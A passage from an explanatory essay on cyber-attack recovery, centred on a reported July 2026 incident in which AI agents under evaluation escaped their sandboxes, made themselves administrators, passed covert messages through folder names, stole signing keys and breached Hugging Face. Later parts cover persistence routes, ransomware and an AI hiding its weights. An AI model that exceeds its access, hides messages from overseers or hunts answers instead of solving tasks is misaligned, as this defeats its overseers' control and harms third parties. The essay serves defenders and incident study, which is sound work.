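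An attacker's ability to learn weakens a reset schedule more than its speed does, because the attacker no longer starts each attempt from nothing. An agent can save its notes and working code on its own machine, where the owner's resets don't reach them. Its average re-entry time then falls after every success, so a reset interval that was short enough last week may be too long today. PLADD allows for one such improvement, but an agent can keep improving after that.

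The assumption that replicas are independent is weakened in the same way. An attacker can reuse code that worked on one replica against an identical one within seconds. If the replicas run different programs, the attacker must still find a separate flaw in each, which used to take a lot of expert time. Several copies of an agent can now search for those flaws at once, before the attack begins. *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (Winterrose, Carter and colleagues, 2014) models attackers who prepare in this way, choosing the order in which to invest in unknown flaws for the platforms that a defender rotates through. Once an attacker has a flaw for every platform in the rotation, switching between them offers little protection.

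Timetables and other patterns are also easy for software to learn. Sandia Lab News describes a test of how quickly machine learning could break a randomly changing defence on a type of network called 1553. The designers' answer was to change the pattern of randomisation before the machine could learn it. That works for a secret the defender can replace, such as a password, a memory layout or the time of the next reset, but not for a flaw in the shop's ordering program, which remains after every reset until someone fixes it.

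## Does rebuilding machines remove an AI attacker?

The reset model assumes that a reset removes the attacker completely. An incident in July 2026 tested that assumption. AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI took over part of its research network and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies rebuilt machines, and OpenAI had to do so twice.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, was responsible for most of what followed. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated machine without direct internet access, but all the sandboxes could fetch software packages from a shared server running a product called Artifactory. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI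 says that the test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Many of the agents stuck on these tasks went looking for the answers instead.

### The first rebuild at OpenAI

Agents began leaving notes for each other on the shared server in May. On 26 June they used a previously unknown flaw in how the server renewed credentials to make themselves administrators. They then created their own accounts and installed plugins that ran their commands. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The on-call staff traced it to the ExploitGym tests and advised that nobody needed to stop them. Heavy agent activity brought the server down late on 4 July.

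While restoring the server on 5 July, staff found one of the accounts and the plugins. Fortune (2026), writing before the report came out, dated the incident to 4 July. Staff took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. It blocked the function the agents had exploited, and new sandboxes no longer received the password that all sandboxes had shared. By most standards this was a good recovery, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

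| Time since the rebuild | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the server failed |
| 47 hours | Agents reached the internet through the server |
| 63 hours | Agents started a new message board on it |
| 7 days | Agents stole its signing key and became administrators again |
| 13 days | Agents running on a different model found the stolen key and used it |

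The old message board had consisted of text files. Fortune reports that on the new one, agents created folders and used the folder names as messages. They regained administrator control through another previously unknown flaw, this time in how the server handled packages. OpenAI didn't notice until an alert on 19 July, six days later.

The first clean-up removed the agents' accounts, their plugins and the shared password, and patched one flaw. Every sandbox could still reach the server, which had other undiscovered flaws, and the tests still included the unsolved tasks. In the PLADD game's terms, the rebuild was a "morph" for the patched flaw but only a "take" for everything else the agents knew.

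Some of that knowledge was in the model itself. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet existed, and later found that training had rewarded agents for improvising such channels. Rebuilding a server does not change habits a model learned in training.

The times in the table are a rough guide to re-entry, because the number of attackers also changed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that helped investigate the incident, says that on 8 July OpenAI started experiments with tens of thousands of agents.

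### From one worker to several clusters

Once on the internet, agents reasoned that Hugging Face might host the answers to their tasks. They found login tokens that some of its users had exposed publicly, and used them to upload malicious datasets. On 11 July, a worker, one of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face, opened one of these and exposed its own passwords. By 16:07 that day, an agent was running commands on a worker. Less than 13 hours later, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator access to several clusters, groups of machines that software manages as one.

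Most of that spread relied on stolen credentials. The IT company noze describes this in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). At 22:43 an agent used the credential of a connector that several clusters shared. Someone had mistakenly put the connector's account in the group with full control, so this one credential gave the agent access to all of those clusters.

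Agents also read a store of 136 keys. One of these could add machines to the company's private network, which ran on Tailscale software. Tailscale says the agent used that key to enroll 181 machines, while noze says the agent reached 181 machines that were already enrolled.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The 3,779 on the first day mostly concerned the escape from OpenAI's sandbox and the channels the agents set up to send commands, rather than attacks on Hugging Face. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677.

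The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff also closed the two flaws in dataset processing, removed the agents' footholds and rebuilt the compromised nodes (machines in a cluster). They replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and tightened the rules on which programs may run on a cluster. They checked the company's published software and found it clean.

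So the company rebuilt only the nodes it knew were compromised. The disclosure doesn't give the number of nodes. OpenAI counts 41 dataset workers on which agents ran code, and noze mentions eleven nodes with programs that restarted themselves. A partial rebuild is much quicker than rebuilding everything, but it works only if the investigators find every affected machine.

Nobody really tested whether the clean-up had shut the agents out. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and investigated the case with Redwood Research, found that the attack wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, a day before the last recorded action. A week later OpenAI blocked the tests altogether. The agents' failure to return is therefore weak evidence that the clean-up would have kept them out.

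The evidence for the credential changes is better. On 20 July OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and asked for them to be cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison recounts from OpenAI's conference talk that this was how OpenAI learned its agents were behind the attack.

### An attacker with disposable machines

The agents' set-up resembled disposable infrastructure. Anzenna, a security vendor, notes that every sandbox run started with a fresh identity and an empty disk, so the agents had to rebuild their tools each time. They kept what they needed on the message board, in public datasets and on text-sharing sites. A script on the captured workers checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds.

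This made the attack hard to interrupt. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the agent rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. Blocking an address or ending one agent's run did little because the attacker could replace either, just as the bicycle shop could replace one of its disposable web servers after a crash.

Such a design depends on where it keeps its data, which defenders can also attack. On 20 July, OpenAI staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and began removing files from an outside account where agents kept tools and stolen credentials. But a criminal group could keep its notes on a server that the victim can't reach.

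OpenAI could also turn the attacker off, which an ordinary victim can't do. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family, although it found one more copy on 29 July. It also locked away the files that contained the models.

### Ordinary mistakes or a new kind of attacker?

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) attributes the incident to a failure of security operations. He argues that engineers have known for decades that sandboxes eventually fail, and that they normally plan for it. But OpenAI gave agents trained to find flaws a shared server with network access. noze makes a similar case about Hugging Face, where the serious damage came from three weaknesses that could be exploited without AI: an over-privileged account, a signing key that a compromised program could read, and a network key left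 where it wasn't needed.

Anzenna agrees that a competent human tester would have recognised every weakness at Hugging Face, but thinks the agents' persistence made the difference. They continued for four and a half days and returned to leads they had dropped. Redwood Research counts about 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face.

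InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that coordination let the agents pursue goals they couldn't have achieved separately. For example, on 10 July one agent found 14 working login tokens for Hugging Face and posted them, so agents in later tests could start with them.

I think Horatau and noze are right about how far the agents got. If the connector's account had been in the correct group, that one credential would not have given access to several clusters. But ordinary mistakes don't explain why OpenAI's rebuilt server was compromised again within a week. Agents found at least three unknown flaws in the same product between 26 June and 13 July, at least two of them after the rebuild. A checklist of common mistakes would not have included those flaws. The agents could not have used them, though, if the server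 had been unreachable from the sandboxes, and OpenAI eventually removed it from that environment.

OpenAI has some interest in stressing how capable the agents were, since the alternative explanation is that its sandbox was badly designed. But it did accept part of the blame. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of security as of alignment (the models pursued goals their developers hadn't intended).

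This is also a single case, and an accidental one. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). An extortionist would have had more reason to delete backups or plant a way back in, so evicting one could be harder. But few criminals in July 2026 could have run tens of thousands of agents on an unreleased model. METR and Redwood Research studied mainly how the agents behaved, so most information about the clean-ups comes from the two companies that carried them out.

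### Where an intruder can outlast a rebuild

Rebuilding a machine replaces the programs on its disk and clears its memory. An intruder can survive that in five other places.

#### Credentials and identity systems

A signing key is an especially bad credential to lose, because anyone who has it can make new login tokens that a server accepts as genuine. Agents stole one at each company. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI found the stolen key in a readable part of the server's cache, along with code for forging tokens. They made a new administrator token and regained control without any hidden program on the server. A nightly rebuild that kept the same signing key would not have stopped them.

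Cancelling a forged token achieves little, because a thief who has the signing key can make another. The owner has to replace the key so that the server rejects every token signed with the old one. This also logs out legitimate users, which is one reason companies put it off. Ordinary tokens can also outlast a rebuild. On 9 July, agents obtained some from OpenAI's server that were valid for a year.

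Recovery therefore requires replacing credentials, usually called rotation, as well as rebuilding machines, but the owner has to know which credentials to replace. The agents had scrambled and compressed the data they sent out of Hugging Face. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after working out the scrambling. It is safer to replace every credential that a compromised machine could read, whether or not anyone can prove it was stolen.

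Tailscale argues that long-lived keys shouldn't be on these machines at all. Instead, a service could issue short-lived credentials, or a proxy could add the credential to each request so that the machine never holds it. An intruder could still send requests through the proxy, but would lose that access when the owner rebuilt the machine. Tailscale sells such a proxy, but admits that its product should have been able to prevent the intrusion.

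#### The control plane

Both companies ran clusters with Kubernetes, software that keeps a list of the programs that should be running and restarts any that stop. If an intruder adds a program to that list, the cluster will start it again whenever a defender ends it or replaces its machine. At OpenAI, agents gained full control of a cluster on 19 July, started their own programs there, and created new entry points from the internet.

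To remove such changes, the owner can compare the accounts, permissions and listed programs with a written configuration stored elsewhere, and delete whatever isn't in it. An intruder with full control may also have altered the comparison tools, in which case it is safer to create a new control plane from the written configuration. OpenAI began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster, its management system, the database and the storage.

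#### Build pipelines and images

Beginning on 9 July, agents at OpenAI tried to replace a trusted image with one of their own. They stored theirs in the shared server's cache under the trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had started from it. Rebuilding a machine from that image would have installed the agents' program.

At Hugging Face, an agent used a stolen key to propose a change to private source code, which made the automated build system run the agent's command. Nobody merged the change into the product. Hugging Face then compared its published images and packages with their expected fingerprints, and they matched.

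That comparison works only if the fingerprints come from before the intrusion and the intruder couldn't edit them. If the fingerprints don't match, the owner has to empty the caches, review the source code and build new images on a fresh build server. A signature check would also have caught the swapped image, unless the intruder had the key for signing images.

#### Firmware

Firmware is software that is stored on a computer's own chips and runs before the operating system starts. In 2018 the security company ESET described LoJax, a malicious program that a Russian espionage group had installed in the firmware of victims' computers. LoJax put the group's software back even after the owner reinstalled Windows or replaced the disk.

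The owner has to write clean firmware to the chip or, if that fails, replace the motherboard. Cloud customers usually can't do either and depend on the provider. For a small business on rented virtual machines, infected firmware is far less likely than a stolen password.

#### Stored data

Hugging Face's intruders got in through stored data. If a rebuilt worker had opened the same malicious dataset with the old software, it would have been compromised again within moments. The owner has to fix the program that reads the data and also isolate or delete the harmful files. At OpenAI, the stored data included the key and the forging tools that agents had left in the cache. Databases are harder, because the owner can't delete everything an intruder might have touched. (No clean-up could take back the test answers that agents had already copied.)

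### In what order should the owner act?

The order of these resets matters because an intruder who still has one way in can use it to regain the others. If the bicycle shop's owner changes the database password while an intruder still controls the web server, the intruder can read the new password. If she rebuilds the server first but leaves the old password working, the intruder can log in to the new server. She has to keep the intruder cut off until she has done both.

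Speed makes this stricter. When captured machines check for commands every five seconds, a gap of ten minutes between two steps is long enough for an agent to notice and create another login. A sensible order for the shop would be:

1. **Prepare quietly.** From a computer the intruder has never touched, the owner puts the backups out of reach, saves the logs, and lists every login, server and program she knows of.
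2. **Cut everything off at once.** She blocks traffic in and out of the shop's servers, and disables every login to the hosting account except a new one of her own.
3. **Take back the control plane.** She removes unknown accounts and scheduled programs, and replaces any signing keys.
4. **Close the way in.** She fixes the flaw the intruder used, or keeps the administration pages offline until she finds it.
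5. **Rebuild.** She makes a new image on a fresh build server, starts new machines from it and destroys the old ones.
6. **Rotate the remaining credentials.** She gives the new passwords only to the new machines.
7. **Reopen and watch.** She loads the checked data, restores outside access a little at a time, and sets an alarm for any attempt to use an old password.

The alarm in the last step takes almost no effort to run. A cancelled password has no legitimate use, so an attempt to log in with one means that either the intruder is back or she forgot to update one of her own programs.

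OpenAI's first clean-up included versions of several of these steps. But staff let the tests resume the next day with agents that could still reach the server, and incident-response leaders didn't yet understand what the message board was for. In the second clean-up, staff stopped the tests first. They then removed 22 administrator accounts and six groups of programs that agents had created, and initially blocked all outbound network access from the sandboxes.

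## Which harms can fast recovery not undo?

Fast recovery cannot undo the theft of data. If an intruder copied the bicycle shop's customer list on the first afternoon, they still have it after the owner has removed them from the system, replaced the servers and changed the passwords.

Restoring a system changes only the owner's machines, so it can't delete copied data from someone else's computer or return money from someone else's account.

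| Harm | What a restore does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped service | Ends the interruption | Sales lost in the meantime |
| Encrypted or altered files | Usually repairs them | Changes made since the last clean copy |
| Copied personal data, trade secrets or AI model weights | Nothing | The thief's copy |
| Completed payment | Nothing | The loss, unless someone can reverse the transfer |
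| Damaged machinery | May prevent further damage | Repairs or replacement |
| Injury or death | May prevent further cases | The harm to the person |

### Extortion without encryption

In theft-only extortion, criminals copy a company's data, leave the originals alone and demand money for not publishing the copies. Backups don't help, because the company still has its data.

The insurer Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) gives the most recent estimate of how common data theft is in ransomware incidents. Theft alone made up 46.4% of the ransomware total in the first half of 2026, down from 57.6% in 2025, and theft combined with encryption made up another 46.4%. A perfect restore would therefore have fully resolved only the remaining 7.1%. It is unclear whether these are shares of losses or of attacks, because the chart's heading refers to losses but the text treats one of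 the 2025 figures as a share of attacks. The sample may also be tiny, since the 2026 percentages match 13, 13 and 2 cases out of 28.

Other counts are lower. Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt* puts the share of extortion cases without encryption at 22% in 2025, after years at around 10% or less. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the security company Arctic Wolf also found 22%, up from 2% in the previous period. Google found just over 15%, according to CyberScoop, but as a share of all financially motivated incidents rather than of extortion cases. Sophos found only 2%, but it surveyed organisations that said ransomware had hit them, and victims whose files were not encrypted may not call the attack ransomware.

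Unit 42 gives four reasons for the shift from encrypting data to stealing it: better backups, software that interrupts encryption, faster copying, and privacy laws that make a leak expensive. If it is right about backups, good recovery has pushed some criminals towards theft, which recovery can't undo.

Victims can pay to have stolen data deleted, but they can't check that the criminals have deleted it. When police took down the LockBit ransomware group in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a newer case, in which criminals stole customer records through the software company Klue in June 2026. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a second criminal group had samples of them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase,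 With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware Claims*, Resilience estimates that 30–40% of stolen data leaks after a payment and 40–50% after a refusal. On those figures, paying lowers the chance of a leak by about ten percentage points.

Only 15% of Coveware's clients in theft-only cases paid in the second quarter of 2026, a record low. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Groups May Pivot Back to Encryption as Data Theft Tactics Falter* reports Coveware's view that criminals may return to encryption for more leverage. The rise in combined attacks at Resilience is consistent with that view. However, Coveware belongs to Veeam, a backup company that would benefit if criminals did return to encryption.

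### Money, machinery and model weights

In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion of the cryptocurrency ether from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Several people at Bybit had to approve each large transfer, but the attackers had altered the web page the approvers used so that it showed a routine transaction. Bybit stayed open and replaced the missing ether within days, partly with loans. But no bank can reverse an ether transfer, and two months later Bybit's chief executive said that other firms had frozen less than 4% of the stolen funds.

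The best-known case of physical damage is Stuxnet, a worm that reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that the worm might have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Cleaning the control computers could prevent further damage, but Iran still had to replace the broken machines.

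Fast recovery can't undo the theft of an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and the developer can't shut down a stolen copy or stop its new owner from training away the safeguards. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA models with approved researchers, someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but many people already had copies. This was a leak rather than a break-in, but stolen weights would be just as hard to recall. Weights lose commercial value as better models come out, but the model keeps any dangerous abilities it had.

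### The Synnovis attack

On 3 June 2024, criminals launched a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which tests blood and other samples for hospitals and family doctors. The effects were worst in south-east London. Two hospital trusts had to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). Services were close to normal by late September, and Synnovis had restored them all by December.

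The data theft took much longer to deal with. The criminals published stolen files on 20 June. According to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025), the files came from an administrative drive, and there is no evidence that the criminals published the main laboratory database. Synnovis obtained a court order against using or republishing the files, which may deter newspapers but is unlikely to deter criminals abroad. The files were so fragmented that it took more than a year to work out whose data they contained. *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* (Scroxton, 2026) reports that another hospital trust confirmed in June 2026, 18 months after the last service came back, that the thieves had data on its patients.

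The attack also harmed patients. Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed in major cyber attack* (2025) counts nearly 600 incidents, 170 of which affected patients' care: one case of severe harm, 14 of moderate and 155 of low. An earlier count had two severe cases. One patient died unexpectedly during the disruption. Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025) reports that King's College Hospital's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The attack was therefore part of the cause, but the patient might have died without it.

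The true number may be higher. Saif Abed, a former NHS doctor, points out in Claims Journal's *NHS Cyberattack in UK Inflicted Long-Term Harm on Patient Health* (2025) that harm from delayed treatment can appear months or years later, when it is hard to link to an attack.

A faster recovery would probably have meant fewer delayed tests and fewer harmed patients. Some patients would still have been harmed, because some can't wait even a day. Digital Health also reported that two-factor authentication, a second check at login, could have prevented the attack, which would have protected the data as well.

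### Theft is faster than recovery

In 2025, the fastest quarter of the intrusions that Unit 42 investigated reached data theft within 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes the year before, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). Unit 42 also mentions one case that took 39 seconds, and times as short as 25 minutes in "AI-assisted scenarios", but doesn't explain whether those scenarios were real attacks. In the Sophos survey, 16% of ransomware victims had fully recovered within a day, 55% within a week and 83% within a month.

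Even recovery in one second wouldn't help if it began after the copying had finished. The defender has to notice the intruder and cut the connection before then. The median dwell time of 14 days that Mandiant reports is 280 times as long as 72 minutes. (The comparison is a little unfair, since it sets a typical intruder against the fastest ones.)

Frequent resets don't solve this either. For a harm that nobody can undo, the first break-in matters most, and resets don't delay it if the attacker's attempts don't build on each other. Resets can interrupt copying, as Sood argues, but the attacker keeps what was already copied and can continue from there after getting back in.

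Limiting the speed of outgoing traffic gives the defender time when the files are large. The biggest of the leaked LLaMA models has 65 billion weights, which take up 130 GB at two bytes each. Copying them takes 17 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second it takes 29 hours, long enough for someone to read an alert. The bicycle shop's customer list is perhaps two megabytes, so copying it would take about two seconds even at the slower speed.

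### How much secrecy can an owner get back?

An owner can't take back a stolen secret, but she can sometimes make it useless. Short-lived credentials become useless automatically when they expire. A password stolen at a random moment will work for another six months on average if it is valid for a year, but only another five minutes if it is valid for ten. Short lifetimes are good protection against thieves who store credentials or sell them on, and Mandiant reports that intruders look for long-lived access tokens in particular. But five minutes is enough time for an agent to copy a customer list or create a new login. An intruder who still controls the web server can also read the next password when it arrives.

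#### Keys that don't expose past traffic

Suppose someone recorded the shop's encrypted traffic last year and steals the server's permanent key today. With some older methods of encryption, the thief could now read every recorded order. A property called forward secrecy prevents this. In the usual method, the two sides share a large prime number p and a base g, and then do the following for each connection:

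1. The shop's server picks a random number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. It signs this with its permanent key to prove that it really is the shop.
2. The customer's browser picks a random number b and sends g^b mod p.
3. Each side raises the number it received to its own secret power. Both get g^(ab) mod p, and derive the encryption key from it.
4. After the connection ends, both sides delete a, b and the encryption key.

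The permanent key only signs messages, so stealing it later doesn't reveal a or b. With a large enough p, no known method on ordinary computers can work out a or b from the recorded messages in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could, unless the two sides use a newer kind of key exchange.

This protects past messages on the network, but the orders are still in the database. An intruder on the server can also read new orders after the server decrypts them, and a thief with the permanent key can impersonate the shop until the owner replaces it.

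#### Keeping less data

A shop that takes 120 orders a day and keeps delivery addresses for seven years has about 307,000 of them. If it deletes them after 90 days, it has 10,800, so a thief gets 96% fewer. An intruder who stays for 20 days can still collect another 2,400 from new orders.

Deleting data conflicts with keeping backups, because the twelve monthly copies that help the owner investigate an old intrusion also contain the addresses she has since deleted. She could encrypt each month's addresses with a separate key, store the keys away from the backups, and destroy each key after 90 days, which would make the old addresses unreadable in every copy. But an intruder who deleted the current keys would make the recent addresses unreadable too, so the keys need as much protection as the backups.

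#### Payments that can wait

Some payments can be reversed for a short time. The insurer Resilience describes a finance chief who joined an audio-only meeting and heard AI-generated voices of the chief executive and a well-known lawyer discussing an urgent acquisition. The finance chief sent the money, but Resilience immediately started a recall through the bank and recovered all of it before the criminals could move it on. This is only one case, and Resilience is reporting its own success.

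A compulsory delay provides that time in advance. The shop's owner could hold any refund to a newly changed bank account for two days and call the customer on the old number. Without the call, the delay achieves little, because an intruder who goes unnoticed for two weeks can wait two days. Resilience also recommends that two people approve each transfer. Bybit had several approvers, but they all relied on the same altered page. A second approver needs to check the payment through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

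### Can people regain control of an AI system?

Some researchers worry that people could lose the means of recovery itself. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which covers cases where nobody controls an AI system any more and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". He thinks response plans are useful only when regaining control is extremely costly but still possible. Where it would otherwise be impossible, he thinks people have to act beforehand to make it possible, even if still extremely costly.

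Gruetzemacher's plan follows the same order as a careful clean-up after an intrusion. People first contain the system by cutting off what it needs, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories or electrical power. They must then remove the threat before switching anything back on, or it will return. Copied weights make removal difficult. In his hypothetical example, an AI system hides pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model once the restrictions end. OpenAI faced a much easier version of this problem with its research model in July 2026, and still missed one copy at first.

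One proposal is to protect the means of recovery with physical and mathematical limits that even a very capable system couldn't get around. Large power stations and grids would keep a rapid manual shutdown that nobody can bypass through a network, and restarting them would require two people to authenticate in person. Robots would stop unless they regularly received cryptographic permission from equipment under human control. Their hardware would enforce this, so new software couldn't remove the requirement.

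One objection is that a superintelligent system would defeat any such measure. Gruetzemacher answers that defenders don't have to outsmart it if they can close off the reliable routes to power and leave only uncertain ones, such as persuading people. But people operate the switches, so persuasion remains a serious weakness. He also doesn't explain how anyone would detect the loss of control in time, and he admits his examples need much more technical work.

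The switches are also dangerous to use, because a widespread power cut would interrupt medical care, food and water for possibly billions of people. Leaders who expect this might hesitate until it is too late. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare emergency food, medicine and power supplies, partly so that they would be willing to order a shutdown.

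## How have organisations fared when they had to recover from an attack?

Large organisations that lose most of their computers to an attack usually get them working again, but none of the nine described here did so fully within a week. Two dates are useful in each case. An organisation reaches minimum service when customers can again get the main thing they came for, even if staff have to provide it by hand. It reaches full service when it is more or less back to normal.

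### Maersk and the server in Ghana

On 27 June 2017 a worm called NotPetya reached the shipping company Maersk through an update to M.E.Doc, the standard accounting program for firms that do business in Ukraine. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that the worm crippled the network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025) reports that Microsoft found a way to break the encryption, but only one device at a time, which was impractical for tens of thousands of machines.

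After the NotPetya attack, Maersk had to rebuild its IT infrastructure. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job he thought would normally take six months (ITPro, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). CIO Dive reports that the company worked almost without IT in the meantime, and that the volume it shipped fell by only 20%.

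New machines are of little use until people can log in to them. In a Windows network, servers called domain controllers hold the list of accounts and control who may use what. Maersk had many of these around the world, and they constantly copied changes from each other, so losing one or two would have done no harm. NotPetya wiped nearly all of them at once. Business Knowledge's *Maersk's NotPetya Meltdown* describes the discovery of one uninfected controller in Ghana as the breakthrough. Andy Greenberg, writing in Wired in 2018, found that a power cut had disconnected it before the worm arrived. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so employees carried it to England by plane.

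The ten days probably cover only the core of the network. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* says that more than 130 Deloitte staff helped Maersk rebuild all its IT systems in five weeks. Estimates of Maersk's loss range from $250 million to $300 million.

Maersk's copies failed together because they were identical and connected. Castro and Liskov had warned that replicas might fail this way. The copy in Ghana survived by accident, but keeping a copy offline on purpose isn't difficult. Andy Powell, who later ran security at Maersk, told a conference that offline backups are critical even in very large networks.

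### Norsk Hydro's manual smelters

In March 2019 ransomware spread through the network of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. IMD's *Northmen vs. pirates*, a business-school case study, says the attack affected 160 sites and the company refused to pay or talk to the attackers. According to Moody's, staff quickly isolated the plants from one another and the smelters switched to manual operation, but several extrusion plants had to close. Norsk Hydro says it checked and cleaned every PC and server, and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups.

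Working by hand went much better in some parts of the business than in others. BTW Media reports that the energy and alumina businesses were soon running normally, while the division that makes extruded aluminium products suffered most. This is probably because a smelter makes much the same metal every day, while workers at an extrusion plant need to know what each customer ordered.

Office work recovered slowly too. Insurance Journal's *Norsk Hydro Cyber Attack Cost It Nearly $52M in First Quarter* (2019) reports that Norsk Hydro postponed its quarterly results by five weeks, to 5 June, while it restored its reporting and billing systems. The company eventually put the total cost at about 800 million kroner (roughly $90 million).

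A key from the attackers might have saved Hydro some of that work. The next case gives an idea of how much.

### Ireland's health service gets the key

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, with about 4,000 locations and 70,000 devices. Criminals launched ransomware on its network early on 14 May 2021, and managers estimated that the ransomware encrypted 80% of the HSE's IT. The HSE switched off the rest of its IT to contain the attack. Doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper, and radiotherapy stopped at five centres for several days.

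Then the HSE had an extraordinary piece of luck. On 20 May, without having received any money, the attackers posted a link to the decryption key. The HSE's security advisers confirmed the next day that it worked. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, gives the progress after that:

| Time since the attack | Servers decrypted | Hospital applications fully restored |
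|---|---|---|
| One month | 47% | 48% |
| Two months | 94% | 85% |
| 130 days | 100% | about 99% of applications of all kinds |

Decrypting a file restores its contents, but someone still has to remove the intruder and decide which system to start first. The advisers had to build a safer version of the attackers' decryption tool, and staff had to load it onto each device. Every machine also had to pass checks before rejoining the network, though at least one possibly infected system went back online without them.

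Much of the delay came from missing information. The HSE had no complete list of its applications, so during the crisis staff had to find out who owned each one, what it ran on and sometimes what it was for. They also didn't know which systems depended on which others. A few employees knew most of this from memory, and everyone else had to wait for them. By contrast, the HSE restored its main identity system, the only part of the network with a written recovery plan, within days.

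PwC thinks it highly likely that the HSE would have lost some data for good without the decryption key. The attackers had encrypted some of the online backups, and the HSE copied data to tape only periodically.

The HSE is best compared with the Department of Health and Beaumont Hospital in Dublin, which were connected to its network and breached by the same attackers. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) describes how monitoring systems raised alarms, and how both organisations called in outside help and blocked the attack on 13 May, before widespread encryption. The HSE's antivirus program had also detected a common attack tool, on six servers on 7 May, and Beaumont warned the HSE on 12 May. The HSE investigated but wrongly concluded that the hospital was a threat to it, when the threat to the hospital was coming from the HSE.

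Even the Department, which avoided most of the damage, took six days to restore email and a month to reconnect to the government's shared services, though this was still far better than 130 days. PwC believes the HSE could probably have prevented the widespread encryption by responding in the same way.

Ireland's Health Service Executive spent €51 million in 2021 responding to a cyberattack, not counting staff time or costs at independently run hospitals. It also expected to need almost €657 million over seven years to improve security, though much of that would have been needed even without the attack.

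### The British Library had backups but no servers

The British Library reports in *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024) that it had safe copies of its digital collections and their catalogue records when it was attacked in October 2023. However, it had nothing suitable to restore them onto because the attackers had destroyed some of its servers.

Fortunately, the library had already approved and bought new equipment, and it began the rebuild in December. The old software was harder to restore, because the library had grown out of several merged institutions and ran many ageing programs. Some no longer had support from their makers, and others wouldn't run on the new, more secure servers. The main cataloguing and lending system was among those the library could not restore in their old form.

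An organisation that can't reinstall a program can't treat the machine running it as disposable, however good its backups are. This limit on recovery-first design doesn't affect the bicycle shop, whose owner can rebuild her server because she can still get every program on it.

The reading rooms and exhibitions stayed open throughout, because staff could fetch many books by hand. They couldn't fetch books by hand from the automated vaults in Yorkshire, and in March 2024 readers still had access to only about half of the physical collection. A searchable catalogue returned on 15 January 2024, eleven weeks after the attack. Email, payroll and finance, which ran on outside cloud services, were hardly affected.

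The library planned an 18-month programme to renew everything else. Databarracks' *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026) calls the recovery a multi-year programme and says it cost more than ten times the ransom demand. Databarracks sells backup services, but the library gave the same explanation, that old systems had to be replaced rather than restored.

A cheap precaution might have stopped the attack. *Statement on British Library’s 2023 ransomware attack* (2025), from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says the attack escalated because an administrator account lacked a second login check. The library had known about this gap since 2020 but had not fixed it, partly because of cost. Staff also had a warning two days before the attack, when monitoring software blocked suspicious activity on an account. They investigated, found nothing obviously malicious, reset the password and unblocked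 the account.

### Co-op and Marks and Spencer

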